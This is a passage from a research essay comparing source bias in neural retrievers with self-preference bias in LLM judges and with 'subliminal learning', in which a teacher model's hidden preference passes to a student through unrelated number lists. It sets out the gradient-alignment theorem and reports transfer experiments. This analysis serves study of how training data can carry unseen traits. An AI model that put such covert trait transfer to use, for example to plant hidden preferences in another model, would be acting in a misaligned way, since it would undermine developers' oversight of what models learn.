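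In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) measured how much judges favour their own answers. They used Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 as a judge agreed 94.5 per cent of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference, and it was the largest among eight judges.

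That measure can be large without any self-preference. If GPT-4's answer is better in 95 per cent of pairs, and people and the judge each independently make mistakes in 10 per cent, the judge will agree with people 90 per cent of the time when they chose GPT-4's answer and 36 per cent of the time when they chose the other, a difference of 0.54. Agreement is lower in the second case because people who pick the usually weaker model are often mistaken.

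Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Self-preference could therefore be a side effect of favouring predictable answers, since a model's own answers are usually predictable to it.

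The result is a correlation, and it excludes GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. Predictable answers may also share a format or phrasing that judges favor for other reasons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and post-training data as possible causes of self-preference, and tries to reduce it through both. If post-training data are a cause, a judge's preference, like a retriever's, could come from either pretraining or later training. The perplexity evidence also comes from models that are old by the standards of late 2026.

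Even a firm result for judges wouldn't apply directly to retrievers, because a judge still predicts words and a retriever no longer does. As a judge reads an answer, it computes how likely each next word is, and the same output layer then produces its verdict. Researchers dispute whether perplexity affects a retriever's scores.

### One step from the same weights

Researchers have also studied how training can change a behaviour that the training data don't mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to favour owls.

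Their theorem explains this for two networks, a teacher and a student, that start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on a loss $L$, such as a loss that falls as it names owls more often. This moves its weights by $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let $J$ hold the slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$, and a step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The teacher's loss, evaluated on the student, changes by

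$$\nabla L\cdot \eta J^\top J\Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0 .$$

So imitation can't raise the loss that the teacher trained on, and it lowers that loss unless $J\Delta$ is zero.

With two weights, let $J = (1, 1)$, $\Delta = (0.2, -0.1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. The teacher's output rises by 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.1), and the loss falls by 0.1. If $\Delta$ were (0.1, −0.1) instead, the teacher's output wouldn't change and the student wouldn't move. A student with different starting weights might have $J = (-1, 1)$. To raise its output, it would move by (−0.1, 0.1), and with the original $\nabla L$ the loss would rise by 0.3.

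This is gradient alignment, which here follows from the set-up because the student imitates a network that has just moved along the other gradient. The alignment is guaranteed only for the first small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones that its training ignored. The student saw only random noise and copied only the spare outputs, yet it classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

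The two gradients were weakly aligned on 78 per cent of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that lay along the digit gradient, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. Very weak alignment can therefore matter if it persists. An experimenter could try the same intervention on retrievers by removing the part of each contrastive update that also lowers the MLM loss, then checking whether source bias shrinks.

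Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, varied the shared parts in a similar experiment. The student reached 75 per cent with the same starting weights and 9.5 per cent with different ones. Training only the layers that the two sets of outputs share gave 73 per cent, while training only the layer for the copied outputs gave 8 per cent. Two tasks with separate output layers can thus affect each other through the layers they share. Word prediction and retrieval have this arrangement.

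Shared weights alone aren't enough, though. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, ordinary convolutional networks learned to recognise both digits and clothes. A teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that started from the same weights and copied only the teacher's digit outputs picked up almost none of the confusion. Learning the confusion had hardly changed those outputs, which is the case where $J\Delta$ is close to zero.

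### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between language models with independent starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that transfer requires shared starting weights, and they think the numbers carry the preference through accidental connections in those weights. Adding the same random noise to teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reported much weaker transfer between different models than within one model.

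Weaker isn't absent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The gains are median increases, among those runs only, in the probability of naming the animal:

| Teacher and student share | Pythia, runs | Pythia, gain | OLMo, runs | OLMo, gain |
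|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" means the order in which the same text appears, and for OLMo it means the text itself. Transfer occurred in every row, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In OLMo, sharing the text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Made-up lists that matched only these frequencies kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

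The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and usually disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential.

In another experiment, more relevant to retrievers, they fine-tuned students from different points in pretraining on numbers from the same teacher. Students with more pretraining generally picked up more of the preference, so what a model learns from the same fine-tuning data can depend on how much pretraining it has had.

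The theorem itself has little bearing on retrievers. Shared starting weights let a preference pass from teacher to student, but the preference didn't come from those weights, since the original model had no special preference for owls. The inheritance account, by contrast, requires the preference, or at least the feature behind it, to be in the backbone already. Most retrievers also learn from human labels rather than from a teacher. TAS-B does have teachers, but their architecture differs from its own, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

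### What limits the comparison

Reward models and judges read the prompt and the answer together, so a preference can depend on the prompt, whereas a preference in a retriever's document vectors affects every search. When Ohi and colleagues put eight strongly biased examples with human scores into the prompt, Llama 2's bias on the first task fell from 0.17 to 0.02 without any change to its weights, but GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32.

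Fine-tuning also has more opportunity to overwrite a retriever's backbone than a reward model's. Retriever fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, uses up to half a million queries, and compares each positive passage with many negatives. These passages nearly always differ in predictability, so the labels can reinforce or correct a preference for predictable text throughout training. A reward model's labels may seldom do the same for preferences about love and freedom. The retriever's inherited preference should therefore be easier to remove than the reward model's, unless the labels support it, as they seem to in MS MARCO.
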